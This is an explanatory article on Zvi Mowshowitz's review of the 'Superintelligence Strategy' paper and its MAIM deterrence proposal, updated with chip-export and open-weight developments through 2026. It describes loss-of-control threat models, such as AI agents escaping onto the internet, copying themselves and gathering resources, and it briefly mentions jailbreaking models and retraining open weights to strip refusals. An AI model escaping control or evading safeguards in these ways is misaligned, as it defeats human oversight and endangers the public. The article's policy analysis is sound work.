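# Zvi Mowshowitz's Review of "Superintelligence Strategy" and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

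## What does "Superintelligence Strategy" propose?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), sets out a plan for the years in which some state might try to build superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The plan centres on a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, and so has a reason not to try. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which any first strike would bring a devastating reply.

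Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group in San Francisco. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. They released the paper in the first week of March 2025, in a standard version and a longer expert version. The Center for AI Safety referred policy professionals to the expert version in *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. The same week, Time published an op-ed summarizing the paper for the general public, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

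Zvi Mowshowitz covers AI news and policy in detail on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. He believes that superintelligence could end humanity, and has little patience with people who disagree. In mid-March 2025, about a week after the paper came out, he reviewed it roughly section by section in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. He wrote that MAIM would be a "highly not crazy proposal" if the assumptions behind it held, and much of his review is about whether they do.

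### The threats, and the strategies the authors reject

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about rival states, about terrorists, and about AI that escapes human control.

Between states, the danger is a sudden shift in the balance of power. If AI comes to do most work, a country's economic weight will depend heavily on how many AI chips it can run. The military danger is more alarming, because nuclear peace rests on each side's ability to hit back after an attack (a second strike), and AI might take that ability away. Kevin Frazier, Dan Hendrycks and Jen Patja (2025) discussed some of the ways this could happen in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, a podcast episode from the legal site Lawfare. An AI that could see through the oceans would reveal where nuclear submarines are, and a breakthrough in missile defence would let one side block the other's retaliation.

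An AI with expert skill in virology or hacking could let a small terrorist group engineer a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, which once took the resources of a state. The great powers have much the same interest in preventing this. Hendrycks compared the situation to the Biological Weapons Convention, because superpowers gain little from having such weapons and lose a great deal if everyone else has them.

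"Superintelligence Strategy" describes three ways humans could lose control of AI. They could lose it slowly, by handing over one decision after another because competitors have already done so. Someone could also release a single capable agent onto the internet, on purpose or by accident, which then gathers resources and copies itself. The third way, and the most important for MAIM, is intelligence recursion, in which AIs take over AI research completely. Competition makes these risks worse, because a government that fears falling behind will tolerate a higher risk of losing control. Mowshowitz adds that companies will too.

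What should a government do about it? The authors consider three existing answers and reject them all.

The hands-off strategy means no required safety testing, no export controls on AI chips, and open release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Its supporters say rules would slow American companies and let China win. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this strategy would give dangerous capabilities to anyone who wants them, including adversaries, and they do not consider it a serious national security policy.

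A moratorium would halt AI development, either now or once models show hazardous abilities. But armed forces want those abilities. States also cannot reliably verify that others have stopped, so each would suspect the others of continuing in secret and carry on.

The monopoly strategy, which is to build superintelligence first, was gaining support in Washington when the paper came out. Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'* that a congressional commission had proposed a state-funded push for superhuman AI modelled on the atomic bomb programme, and that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had just described the country as "at the start of a new Manhattan Project". *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that such a plan assumes rivals will "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" when they could act to prevent it. Hendrycks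 argued in the Lawfare interview that the United States could not carry out the plan secretly, because satellites would spot a trillion-dollar datacenter in the desert and people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing. He also thought the American lead over China had become too small to base a strategy on.

MAIM combines elements of the two more serious alternatives. Like a moratorium, it aims to stop at least the most dangerous kind of project, but it relies on the threat of sabotage rather than on promises. It also shares the monopoly strategy's premise that whoever gets superintelligence first might dominate everyone else.

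### Intelligence recursion

That premise depends on speed. AI already helps human researchers, but people limit the pace of research as long as they direct it. In an intelligence recursion, which many writers call "recursive self-improvement", the research is fully autonomous. Many AIs together design the next generation, which then does the same.

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this with round numbers. They imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. On paper, that is the labour of a million researchers working around the clock, whereas Hendrycks put OpenAI's research staff at about 200. Hendrycks and colleagues suppose only a tenfold speedup overall, which would still fit a decade of AI progress into a year. The smaller figure is sensible, because experiments also take chips and time, and 10,000 copies of one AI may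 well get stuck in the same places.

A tenfold speedup is enough for the argument. If one of two otherwise equal states starts its recursion six months before the other, it will have made the equivalent of five years' progress at the old pace by the time the second starts. If the process does not quickly level off, a lead that would mean little in an ordinary technology race could become a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that one state could dominate all others, including nuclear powers.

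The same speed leaves people very little time to check what the AIs are doing. Hendrycks noted that the three most-cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think humans might lose control of such a process. A state that starts a recursion therefore risks everyone's safety as well as its own, and the case for MAIM begins with that risk.

### Why a state would hold back

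"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that when a rival is close to superintelligence, a state can decide that the project is intolerable without knowing whether superintelligence is controllable, a question on which experts disagree. A rival that keeps control of its superintelligence can use it against the state, perhaps by making the state's nuclear weapons useless. If the rival loses control, the superintelligence threatens every country.

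In the Time op-ed, the authors ask American readers to imagine the roles reversed. If Beijing were on the verge of a recursion, they write, the United States would face an existential threat whether or not Beijing could control the outcome, and might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacenters. Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would reason the same way about an American project.

The rival also needs the means to act, and "Superintelligence Strategy" bases this part of its argument on the physical requirements of training. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips, and the paper predicts that the cost will keep growing, so only very large facilities will be able to do it. Such facilities are easy to find. They are also hard to protect, because they depend on a lot of equipment and many people, and an attacker has to get through at only one point.

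Saboteurs also have an advantage because a state that wants a monopoly has to hold off every capable rival, and any one of them can stop its project. The op-ed gives Putin little chance of getting superintelligence first, for example, but Russia does not have to be in the race to sabotage another state's project.

A government that sees all this should conclude that a bid for sole control would probably fail and would also cause a crisis, so it holds back. If deterrence works, nobody sabotages anything. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they are not advocating attacks on AI projects, and the threat they describe is conditional. It still has to be believable, and in the op-ed they call for the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of rivals' AI programmes.

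### The analogy with MAD

The United States had the only atomic bombs for about four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. In time both countries built forces that could survive a surprise attack and then destroy the attacker, so a first strike would have been suicidal. The standoff lasted for decades, and neither side needed to trust the other or like the arrangement.

Hendrycks and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. An attempt at monopoly gives way to a standoff in which both sides know they are vulnerable, and this deters each from the most dangerous move. But under MAD an aggressor loses its cities after it attacks, while under MAIM it loses an AI project before the project is finished. The MAIM threat is therefore far less terrible to carry out, which could make it easier to believe, but a state that gambles and fails also loses much less.

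Hendrycks does not rely heavily on the comparison with MAD. He told Frazier and colleagues that he chose the acronym largely to allude to MAD and that there are many differences. Another of his comparisons is to cyberattacks on power grids. China and the United States could each seriously damage the other's grid, but neither does, because the other would retaliate and their economies depend on each other.

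### A prediction and a recommendation

Mowshowitz separates two claims that the paper mixes together, a descriptive claim that states will fall into some rough form of MAIM by default and a normative claim that they should deliberately build a better form of it.

"Superintelligence Strategy" makes the descriptive claim more strongly than the later op-ed and interview do. Its abstract says that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" that AI superpowers face. The op-ed says only that its writers "expect it will become the default regime" as nations wake up to the possibility. In the interview, two weeks after publication, Hendrycks said that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think the idea had been on China's radar. The later versions are much easier to defend. They make MAIM a forecast about what governments will do once they believe in superintelligence,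 and most governments did not believe in it in March 2025.

The normative claim starts from the worry that an unplanned MAIM would be dangerous because states might misread each other's actions or jump straight to violence. "Superintelligence Strategy" therefore borrows another Cold War idea, the escalation ladder, which is a list of hostile actions ordered from mild to severe that lets each side signal before it goes further. The paper calls any action on the ladder that disrupts a rival's project a "maiming attack". The ladder begins with espionage, which disrupts nothing but lets a state learn what its rivals are doing. The next steps are covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical strikes on datacenters, in that order. At the top are threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks thinks that states would rarely have reason to go that far, and called physical strikes "pretty needless"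 given the milder options.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes several measures to keep the regime stable. The most basic is for the powers to share an understanding of the escalation ladder, so that a government whose AI project suddenly fails does not mistake the failure for the start of a general war.

Hendrycks also wants datacenters built far from cities. This would be the AI equivalent of "city avoidance", a nuclear planning doctrine of aiming at military bases and sparing the population. An attack on a remote datacenter that shares no power supply with a city would harm far fewer people, so it would be less likely to provoke a war.

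"Superintelligence Strategy" also recommends that states not harden their AI projects against attack, because deterrence requires that each side be able to stop the other. If one side could make its datacenters invulnerable, the other might feel that it had to strike before the hardening was complete. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972 for a similar reason. Hendrycks applied the same reasoning to secrecy. He argued that American AI companies would need many years to build security good enough to keep out a superpower, and would lose much of their foreign talent. He also thought such security would make the world less stable.

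The last group of measures is meant to help states tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. A datacenter that runs a consumer chatbot should be safe from attack, but a state will hold its fire only if it can see that this is what the datacenter does. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections, and cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft fly over and photograph their territory. They suggest that the inspectors could be AIs, which would examine code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was keeping to agreed limits. Its owner would then not have to reveal trade or military secrets. They admit that this is speculative, but the proposal depends heavily on verification, because the difference between ordinary AI research and the start of a recursion may not be visible from outside the building.

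MAIM would block a unilateral dash for superintelligence, but it wouldn't stop AI development in general. Hendrycks expects companies to keep developing AI as fast as they can, and countries to keep competing in robotics, chips and drones.

"Superintelligence Strategy" presents the standoff as a way to gain time, not to block intelligence recursion for ever. It ends by describing a later, slower recursion that several countries would supervise together, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that this would come "much later on".

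Deterrence of this kind works only on states, and only if few of them can build frontier AI, so Hendrycks and colleagues add two more parts to the strategy. Nonproliferation would keep advanced AI chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness would use AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces, above all by making chips at home so that the country no longer depends on Taiwan for them.

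## Which parts of the paper did Mowshowitz accept?

Mowshowitz agreed with most of what the paper says about the dangers. He also accepted two of its three proposals, nonproliferation and competitiveness, which he called "highly conventional and traditional". His main complaint about them was that the United States was doing even the conventional work badly.

### Loss of control

Mowshowitz calls the section on loss of control "excellent given its brevity". He extends its worry about competition between states to companies and individuals, who may also have to hand their decisions to a superintelligence or lose to a rival that does. He also stresses "meaningful" in "meaningful human control", because people who formally oversee an AI but can't overrule it in practice have already lost control.

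Nor does he assume that everyone will try to avoid this. Some people, he writes, would welcome it.

If he is right about companies, even a successful MAIM would leave part of the danger in place. The threat of Chinese sabotage gives the US government a reason to stop American labs from pursuing projects that China would sabotage, but the labs would still race each other on anything short of that.

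Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to control an intelligence recursion if someone starts one. Mowshowitz doubted that these would be enough. He added that good answers to this problem would be a reason to build superintelligence, not to adopt MAIM.

### Nonproliferation

Mowshowitz thinks that whether governments should try to keep powerful AI away from terrorists at all depends on facts nobody has yet. If attackers and defenders get similar AI, the defenders might win. But much critical infrastructure runs on old software, and its operators are slow to install fixes. Restrictions have downsides even when they work. He still wants governments to prepare them now, because restrictions improvised in a crisis would do more damage to the economy and to people's freedom.

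Hendrycks and colleagues base their version on the controls that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from spreading. They call its three parts compute security, information security and AI security.

Compute security treats advanced AI chips rather like enriched uranium. Governments would license exports, track the chips and stop smugglers. Features built into the chips could help. Geolocation reports where a chip is, geofencing stops it from working outside an approved area, and remote attestation lets someone elsewhere verify what software it is running. Manufacturers could also limit how many chips a buyer can link together and make the hardware difficult to tamper with.

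Mowshowitz called export controls a "deeply ordinary and obviously wise policy". Some opponents describe plans to enforce them as a step towards global totalitarian surveillance, and he replied that many industries already operate under such rules. That is a good defence of export licences but a weaker one of chips that shut themselves down when they cross a border, a requirement few industries face.

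Information security means protecting model weights from theft. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge. Mowshowitz thought the rest of the plan implied that developers should secure the weights of frontier models.

He was more sceptical of AI security, the safeguards that developers put on the models themselves. These resemble the screening by DNA synthesis companies, which refuse orders for known pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers can make these safeguards "significantly resistant to manipulation", but Mowshowitz was "not yet convinced". He pointed out that no developer could stop users from jailbreaking its model (tricking it into answering requests it should refuse) without making the model much less useful to everyone else. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with some skill can retrain the model to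 drop its refusals.

### The easier problems

Hendrycks and colleagues include a table that separates "tame technical subproblems" from "wicked problems". A tame problem has a clear goal, and engineers can tell when they have reached it. A wicked problem, an older term from social planning, has no final solution and changes as people respond to it. They class keeping MAIM stable as a wicked problem. Mowshowitz went through the tame problems one at a time.

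| Tame subproblem | Mowshowitz's comment in March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Train AI systems to refuse harmful requests | Every useful system can still be jailbroken |
| Prepare cyberattacks on AI datacenters | The one item that is not obviously a good idea; any such work is presumably secret |
| Add geolocation to AI chips through a firmware upgrade | Probably feasible, but nobody has done it |
| Patch known vulnerabilities in AI developers' computers | He hopes this is going well, but AI will soon automate attacks on all systems, including old ones that run critical infrastructure |
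| Design military drones | Design and production both fall short of what the military importance of drones calls for |
| Improve AI at economically valuable tasks | Rapid progress, though people keep dropping the ball |
| Research ways to make current AIs follow instructions | Researchers are working on it, but it probably deserves ten times the investment |

As the last item shows, the tame work may help little with the wicked problem behind it. Mowshowitz expects the methods that make today's AIs follow instructions to fail on a superintelligence. He takes some comfort that researchers mostly know this.

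### Competitiveness and the law

Mowshowitz found the section on competitiveness "somewhat tacked on", though he agreed with nearly all of it. Few people object to building more AI chips and drones at home, but they disagree about how to do it. Donald Trump shared the goal of making chips in America, but wanted to end the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, and rely on tariffs instead. Mowshowitz thought this plan was economically deluded. He also called making it easier for AI scientists to move to the United States "the most obvious thing in the world to do", and the failure to do it a "massive unforced error".

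He had more questions about the legal proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues would give AI agents a duty of reasonable care towards the public and a duty of care towards their principal, the person or company they act for. Agents would also have a duty not to lie, and markets would settle the rest.

Suppose a shipping company's agent invents a safety certificate and a warehouse burns down. The agent has failed in its duty, but it has no money to pay damages. Mowshowitz asks whether the user, the developer or the company that deployed the agent should be liable, but finds no answer in the paper. He also asks whether an agent can sign a contract or make a payment, and when doing so binds the human it works for. "Superintelligence Strategy" mentions the difficulty that many crimes require a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*), but doesn't say how a court should deal with it.

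"Superintelligence Strategy" says even less about an agent that has escaped human control. Its one suggestion is to encourage other AIs not to do business with the agent. This is a bigger gap than the others, because escaped agents are one of the paper's three routes to losing control, and a legal duty has little force when there is nobody to sue. Mowshowitz allows that such a short section couldn't cover everything, and the paper explicitly leaves the question of AI rights for later.

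### Secure weights and vulnerable projects

Mowshowitz did not discuss a tension between two parts of the strategy. Nonproliferation requires AI companies to secure their model weights, while MAIM requires rival states to be able to see what those companies are doing and stop it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that MAIM keeps rival projects "visible and vulnerable to each other". But a spy with enough access to a lab's network to learn whether a recursion has begun may also be able to copy the weights.

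Hendrycks's answer is to aim for security that would stop terrorists but not superpowers. He said in the Lawfare interview that superpowers have little interest in biological weapons. If he is right, it would matter much less if Chinese spies stole a model that can help make these weapons than if a terrorist group did.

Mowshowitz had hoped AI developers were doing a decent job of patching their systems. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote six months later that security at most labs was "remarkably lax" and that well-resourced states could access their information. They use this as evidence that MAIM is feasible. They also give a new reason to think hardening the labs would be destabilizing. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

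In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford draws a different conclusion from the same weakness. If China can steal the weights of an American superintelligence, the United States may never get the monopoly MAIM is supposed to prevent.

Hendrycks's answer depends on superpowers being able to do far more than terrorists. Plenty of attackers fall between the two, such as North Korea's state hackers and the better criminal gangs, and it isn't clear whether a lab's security should stop them. The gap may also shrink. If AI automates hacking, as Mowshowitz expects, weaker groups will be able to carry out attacks that only a state could manage before, and a lab will need ever better security just to keep terrorists out. A stolen copy of a model could also be stolen again if the thief's own computers are poorly secured.

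The conflict is less severe for some forms of MAIM. Cutting off a datacenter's electricity does not require access to the weights, and neither do the AI-assisted inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. But nobody has built such an inspection system, and a physical attack is more likely than a quiet cyberattack to start a war. For now, MAIM would have to rely mostly on espionage and hacking, which good information security would block.

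### Chips and weights since March 2025

When Mowshowitz wrote his review, the United States seemed about to tighten its export controls considerably. The Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers, and placed new controls on some model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Industry and American allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

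It then loosened the controls on China. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, normally refused licences to sell China chips as good as Nvidia's H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review and required, among other conditions, independent testing of the chips in the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in a press release that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

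Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting time on chips that somebody else owned, for example in a datacenter in Malaysia. They could not freely buy the best chips, even for their offices abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, another law firm's briefing, notes that BIS restated this restriction in May 2026.

In November 2026 the government moved to close this gap with a rule that BIS (2026) said would stop companies from using datacenters in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a datacenter that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than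 it takes to train a frontier model. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass the chips on.

The rule followed a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

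Mowshowitz was right that export controls had broad support, since they survived a change of administration. But the policy has been much less steady than "deeply ordinary" suggests. Commerce Department tracking of AI chips was still only a Senate proposal in November 2026, ABC News reported. The new rules mainly target China, so they do more to help American competitiveness than to keep AI away from terrorists.

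Protection for model weights weakened in one respect when the November rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the category that would have put some weights under export control. A larger problem is that developers publish the weights of very capable models, so no one needs to steal them.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match the best publicly available proprietary models. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a benchmark score that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the usual gap at about four months. The real gap may be larger, because these comparisons leave out labs' private models. General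 benchmark scores are also a weak measure of skill in virology.

Even perfect security at the leading American labs might delay a terrorist group by only a few months. Chip controls would add little, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on a single server scored only ten points below the overall leader on a widely used index.

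The American government has not decided what to do about this. Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. In early August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that a planned government review of advanced AI would leave out open models. Eight days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include the powerful ones. The review is voluntary, and Moonshot, which makes the leading open-weight model, is in China.

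## Why did Mowshowitz doubt that MAIM would hold?

Most of Mowshowitz's doubts concern the descriptive claim that a crude form of MAIM is already the default, which he finds "rather strange" to assume. He is much more open to the normative claim that states should deliberately build a better version.

If states would sabotage each other's AI projects anyway, governments have to manage that danger whether or not they like MAIM. Otherwise, someone would first have to create the threat of sabotage, and a government can reasonably ask whether it wants to.

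Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also couldn't tell which claim the paper was making. A commenter who defended the paper under their essay granted that this "could have been clearer". The commenter said the descriptive claim is only that states have the means and the motive to cripple a rival's project, as long as such projects need a vast concentration of chips. The normative claim, according to the commenter, is that states should keep AI projects vulnerable even as the technology changes, for example if training comes to need less centralized computing.

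This is clearer and more modest than the paper. But means and motive deter a state that is tempted to race only if that state believes they are real.

Mowshowitz allows that MAIM is "trivially true" in one sense, because MAD is still in effect and a global nuclear war would presumably end everyone's superintelligence projects. But he doubts that states have reliable options well short of nuclear war.

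### What everyone has to believe

MAIM, he writes, essentially requires common knowledge, meaning something that everyone knows, knows that the others know, and so on. Hendrycks and colleagues say much the same about one part of it, each side's readiness to maim. Mowshowitz's list is longer. Everyone must "feel the superintelligence", his phrase for taking the prospect seriously, and everyone must also be confident that:

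- at least one other major player takes it seriously too
- another state will escalate to stop anyone who goes for it
- the escalation will either succeed or end in total war

Suppose an American project is weeks away from handing all of its research over to AIs, and the Chinese government has found out and is deciding whether to attack the project's datacenters. If everyone had held all of these beliefs from the start, the US government would have stopped the project earlier, and the Chinese government would not face this decision.

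Suppose American leaders don't take superintelligence seriously. They see an expensive software project, and Chinese warnings about it sound like bluster. If China attacks, the Americans will think the attack was unprovoked. If Chinese leaders don't take superintelligence seriously, they make no threat and the project goes ahead.

Both governments might take MAIM seriously while Washington wrongly thinks that Beijing does not. Washington would then go ahead with an AI project that MAIM was meant to deter, and Beijing would respond. Mowshowitz calls a threat that is real but not believed "a central failure mode". It is particularly bad because the threat prevents nothing and the two countries end up in a confrontation that neither expected.

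Washington might also know that Beijing is alarmed but judge that it would never dare attack a nuclear power. Or it might expect an attack but think the project could survive it. If engineers can restore the work from backups in a few weeks, Washington can accept sabotage as a delay and continue the project.

Total war would certainly stop the American project, but it would also ruin China, so the more likely an attack is to end that way, the less reason Washington has to believe that Beijing would launch one. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney notes that China may be less likely to attack if it expects a strong American response. MAIM therefore needs sabotage that can stop a project without escalating to total war.

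Delaney also puts numbers on a similar chain of conditions. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks it 60% likely that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three conditions hold, and Delaney concludes that MAIM probably won't happen, even though he considers each step more likely than not. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, and the middle one counts only delays from actual attacks, leaving out a threat so effective that China never has to carry it out.

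### Noticing and believing

Hendrycks and Khoja answered the paper's critics in a September 2025 essay, six months after the review. They don't name Mowshowitz, but the critics they do name had raised many of the same objections. Khoja thought the essay perhaps made a better case for deterrence than the paper had.

Mowshowitz thinks states might stand idly by while a rival was on the cusp of superintelligence, though the paper claims they would not. They may not realize what is happening or understand what it implies. They may also think the danger is probably real but be unwilling to risk a war without being certain. Superintelligence is much less well defined than a nuclear bomb and has no clear threshold. Leaders would also be strongly tempted to decide that the danger isn't real if accepting it meant they had to do something terrifying.

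Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on rival AI projects, and military hackers need little reason to prepare attacks on datacenters, because this is their job even when the stakes are low. They add that many American national security analysts already understand the argument about superintelligence, and that "we should assume" Chinese analysts are just as alert.

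This is a good answer to whether China would notice, because it would be surprising if Chinese spies were not watching American AI labs. It is weaker on whether China's leaders would believe what their analysts told them, since they can ignore even an excellent report. The claim about Chinese analysts is also only an assumption, and six months earlier Hendrycks himself had said he didn't think the idea had been on China's radar.

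One reason for doubt, according to Delaney, is that China could follow an American project closely and still misjudge it. More of the influential people in China than in the United States seem sceptical that large language models will lead to superintelligence, and they could turn out to be wrong. But he expects China's awareness to grow a lot, and he thinks an intelligence explosion would probably take months or years, which would give a sceptical government some time to change its mind.

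### North Korea and Iran

Even a government that believes in the danger may do nothing about it. Mowshowitz's main example is North Korea, which gambled that nobody would escalate far enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons, and was right. Nuclear weapons were a far more obvious danger than superintelligence is, because everybody knew what they could do. He describes humanity's record of following through as "highly spotty" and its record on preemptive war as worse, since states have failed to attack when the threat was real and have attacked when there was none.

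He uses the same point against the paper's case for rejecting the monopoly strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues chart what might follow from an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, to show how dangerous it would be. Mowshowitz agrees that escalation and even war are possible, but calls the chart "too pessimistic". It depends on China taking superintelligence seriously enough to risk war before anyone had built it, which he thinks is "very far from obvious". Strikes of this kind have been rare, even when they would have made strategic sense, and a successful one does not automatically lead to a wider conflict.

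Mowshowitz does not recommend a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and an American race to build one would force China to race too, when, as he saw it in March 2025, China hadn't been trying very hard. But his criticism shows how much of "Superintelligence Strategy" depends on the premise that China would risk war to stop an American project. If that is true, the project is very dangerous and MAIM has a good chance of working. Otherwise, the project carries less risk of war, and there is less to deter Washington from starting it.

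Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people don't yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but answer that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also compare MAIM to what they call the "ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". American bombers had struck Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, after Mowshowitz wrote his review.

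Iran is a counterexample to North Korea because it shows that a great power will sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas MAIM needs China or Russia to be willing to attack the United States, or the reverse. Delaney points out that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict. The possibility of an attack also failed to deter Iran, which kept enriching uranium for many years. The case therefore supports the prediction that states will sabotage each other's projects, but not the prediction that the threat of sabotage will make them hold back.

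Norms will probably change, but they may not do so in time. The world had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima before MAD became widely accepted. There may be no equally clear demonstration of superintelligence until one country already has it.

### What a few months are worth

According to Mowshowitz, "Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that a well-resourced sabotage effort would delay a project by at least some months. He isn't sure of even that. Human saboteurs will probably become less effective as AIs do more of the work and check it for errors. Cyberattacks will get harder once developers take defense seriously and accept the tradeoffs. A project presumably keeps backups, and he sees no obvious way to stop a large training run indefinitely with limited means. Developers could also hide their datacenters or spread the work over many sites, if they were willing to give up some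 efficiency.

Hendrycks and Khoja stress how fragile AI development is now. Developers cannot easily put their huge, hot datacenters underground, and powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI chips for months or years. A developer that tried to protect itself against all of this would fall behind its competitors.

The claim that datacenters are vulnerable to physical attack has held up. On 1 March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran hit two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates with Shahed drones, according to X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026). A third commercial datacenter, in Bahrain, was also hit. China could presumably do far more damage with missiles than Iran did with drones.

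But Hendrycks and Khoja describe current AI development, while Mowshowitz is worried about later development, and they don't answer his point about AIs that catch sabotage. The supply chain argument is also limited, because a blockade stops a project from getting new chips but doesn't affect the ones it already has. Delaney offers a better answer, which is that China could plant hidden malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim that it had, and the United States might then be afraid to use its own AI for anything important. The bluff could work even against very good error checking, as long as the Americans weren't sure they had found everything.

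Mowshowitz doubts that a delay of a few months would be worth much, but he may be too quick to dismiss it. In an example from "Superintelligence Strategy", a six-month head start on a recursion is worth five years' progress, and sabotage that held the leader back for six months would eliminate that lead.

The six months would mostly benefit a close competitor, though. China could use the time to catch up, but Russia would have to attack repeatedly. If China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, it would also seem very much to be making its own bid for dominance, and Delaney expects the United States would probably escalate in response. Two countries starting a recursion at the same time would be little comfort to anyone who, like Mowshowitz, mainly fears losing control of AI.

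Hendrycks and Khoja see other benefits in sabotage that doesn't fully stop a project. Mild attacks would show a rival how alarmed other states were and that they might go further. If states tied their threats to recursion in particular, the rival might choose a less risky way to develop AI. It would also have to divert money from research to defences. If it continued despite the attacks, its intentions would be clear.

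These are sensible reasons to think that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to stop a determined state, but they don't show that it would deter one. On deterrence, Hendrycks and Khoja say only that they don't believe a state would pursue dominance at all costs if it anticipated such a robust response, and Mowshowitz objects that the state may not anticipate it.

### Keeping the conflict limited

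More forceful attacks would do more damage to a project but would also be more likely to start a war. Mowshowitz thinks missile strikes on many datacenters would probably lead to full-scale war, and perhaps to nuclear war almost automatically. He asks whether any form of sabotage can be relied on both to work and to stay within "the AI realm".

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes agreeing on an escalation ladder and putting datacenters far from cities. Mowshowitz notes that states took some similar steps during the Cold War. But other states and groups have hidden and hardened their programmes, and placed military targets inside civilian infrastructure so that an attacker would have to kill civilians. A government that wanted to win the race would have good reason to do the same.

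Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from any race to superintelligence. They argue that rational states would escalate anyway without cooperation, and that MAIM would at least give them ways to signal and verify.

Whether this succeeds depends again on the descriptive claim that states would attack by default. If they would, a shared escalation ladder and some inspections are clearly better than nothing. But if Mowshowitz is right that they might well do nothing, a government that prepares for sabotage and advertises its willingness to use it adds a new risk of war. That might still be right if the alternative is that someone builds a superintelligence nobody can control, but this is a different argument, and it has to show more than that races are dangerous.

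Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague threat can deter, and cite American generals who have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. But that threat might equally weaken MAIM by deterring China from attacking an American datacenter, especially one that shares a power grid with a city.

### The US–China talks of 2026

When Mowshowitz wrote his review, the American and Chinese governments showed little public sign of holding the beliefs on his list. Eighteen months later, the leaders of both countries were discussing superintelligence by name.

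After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries would also set up a channel to discuss "SI incidents". Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would tell the other.

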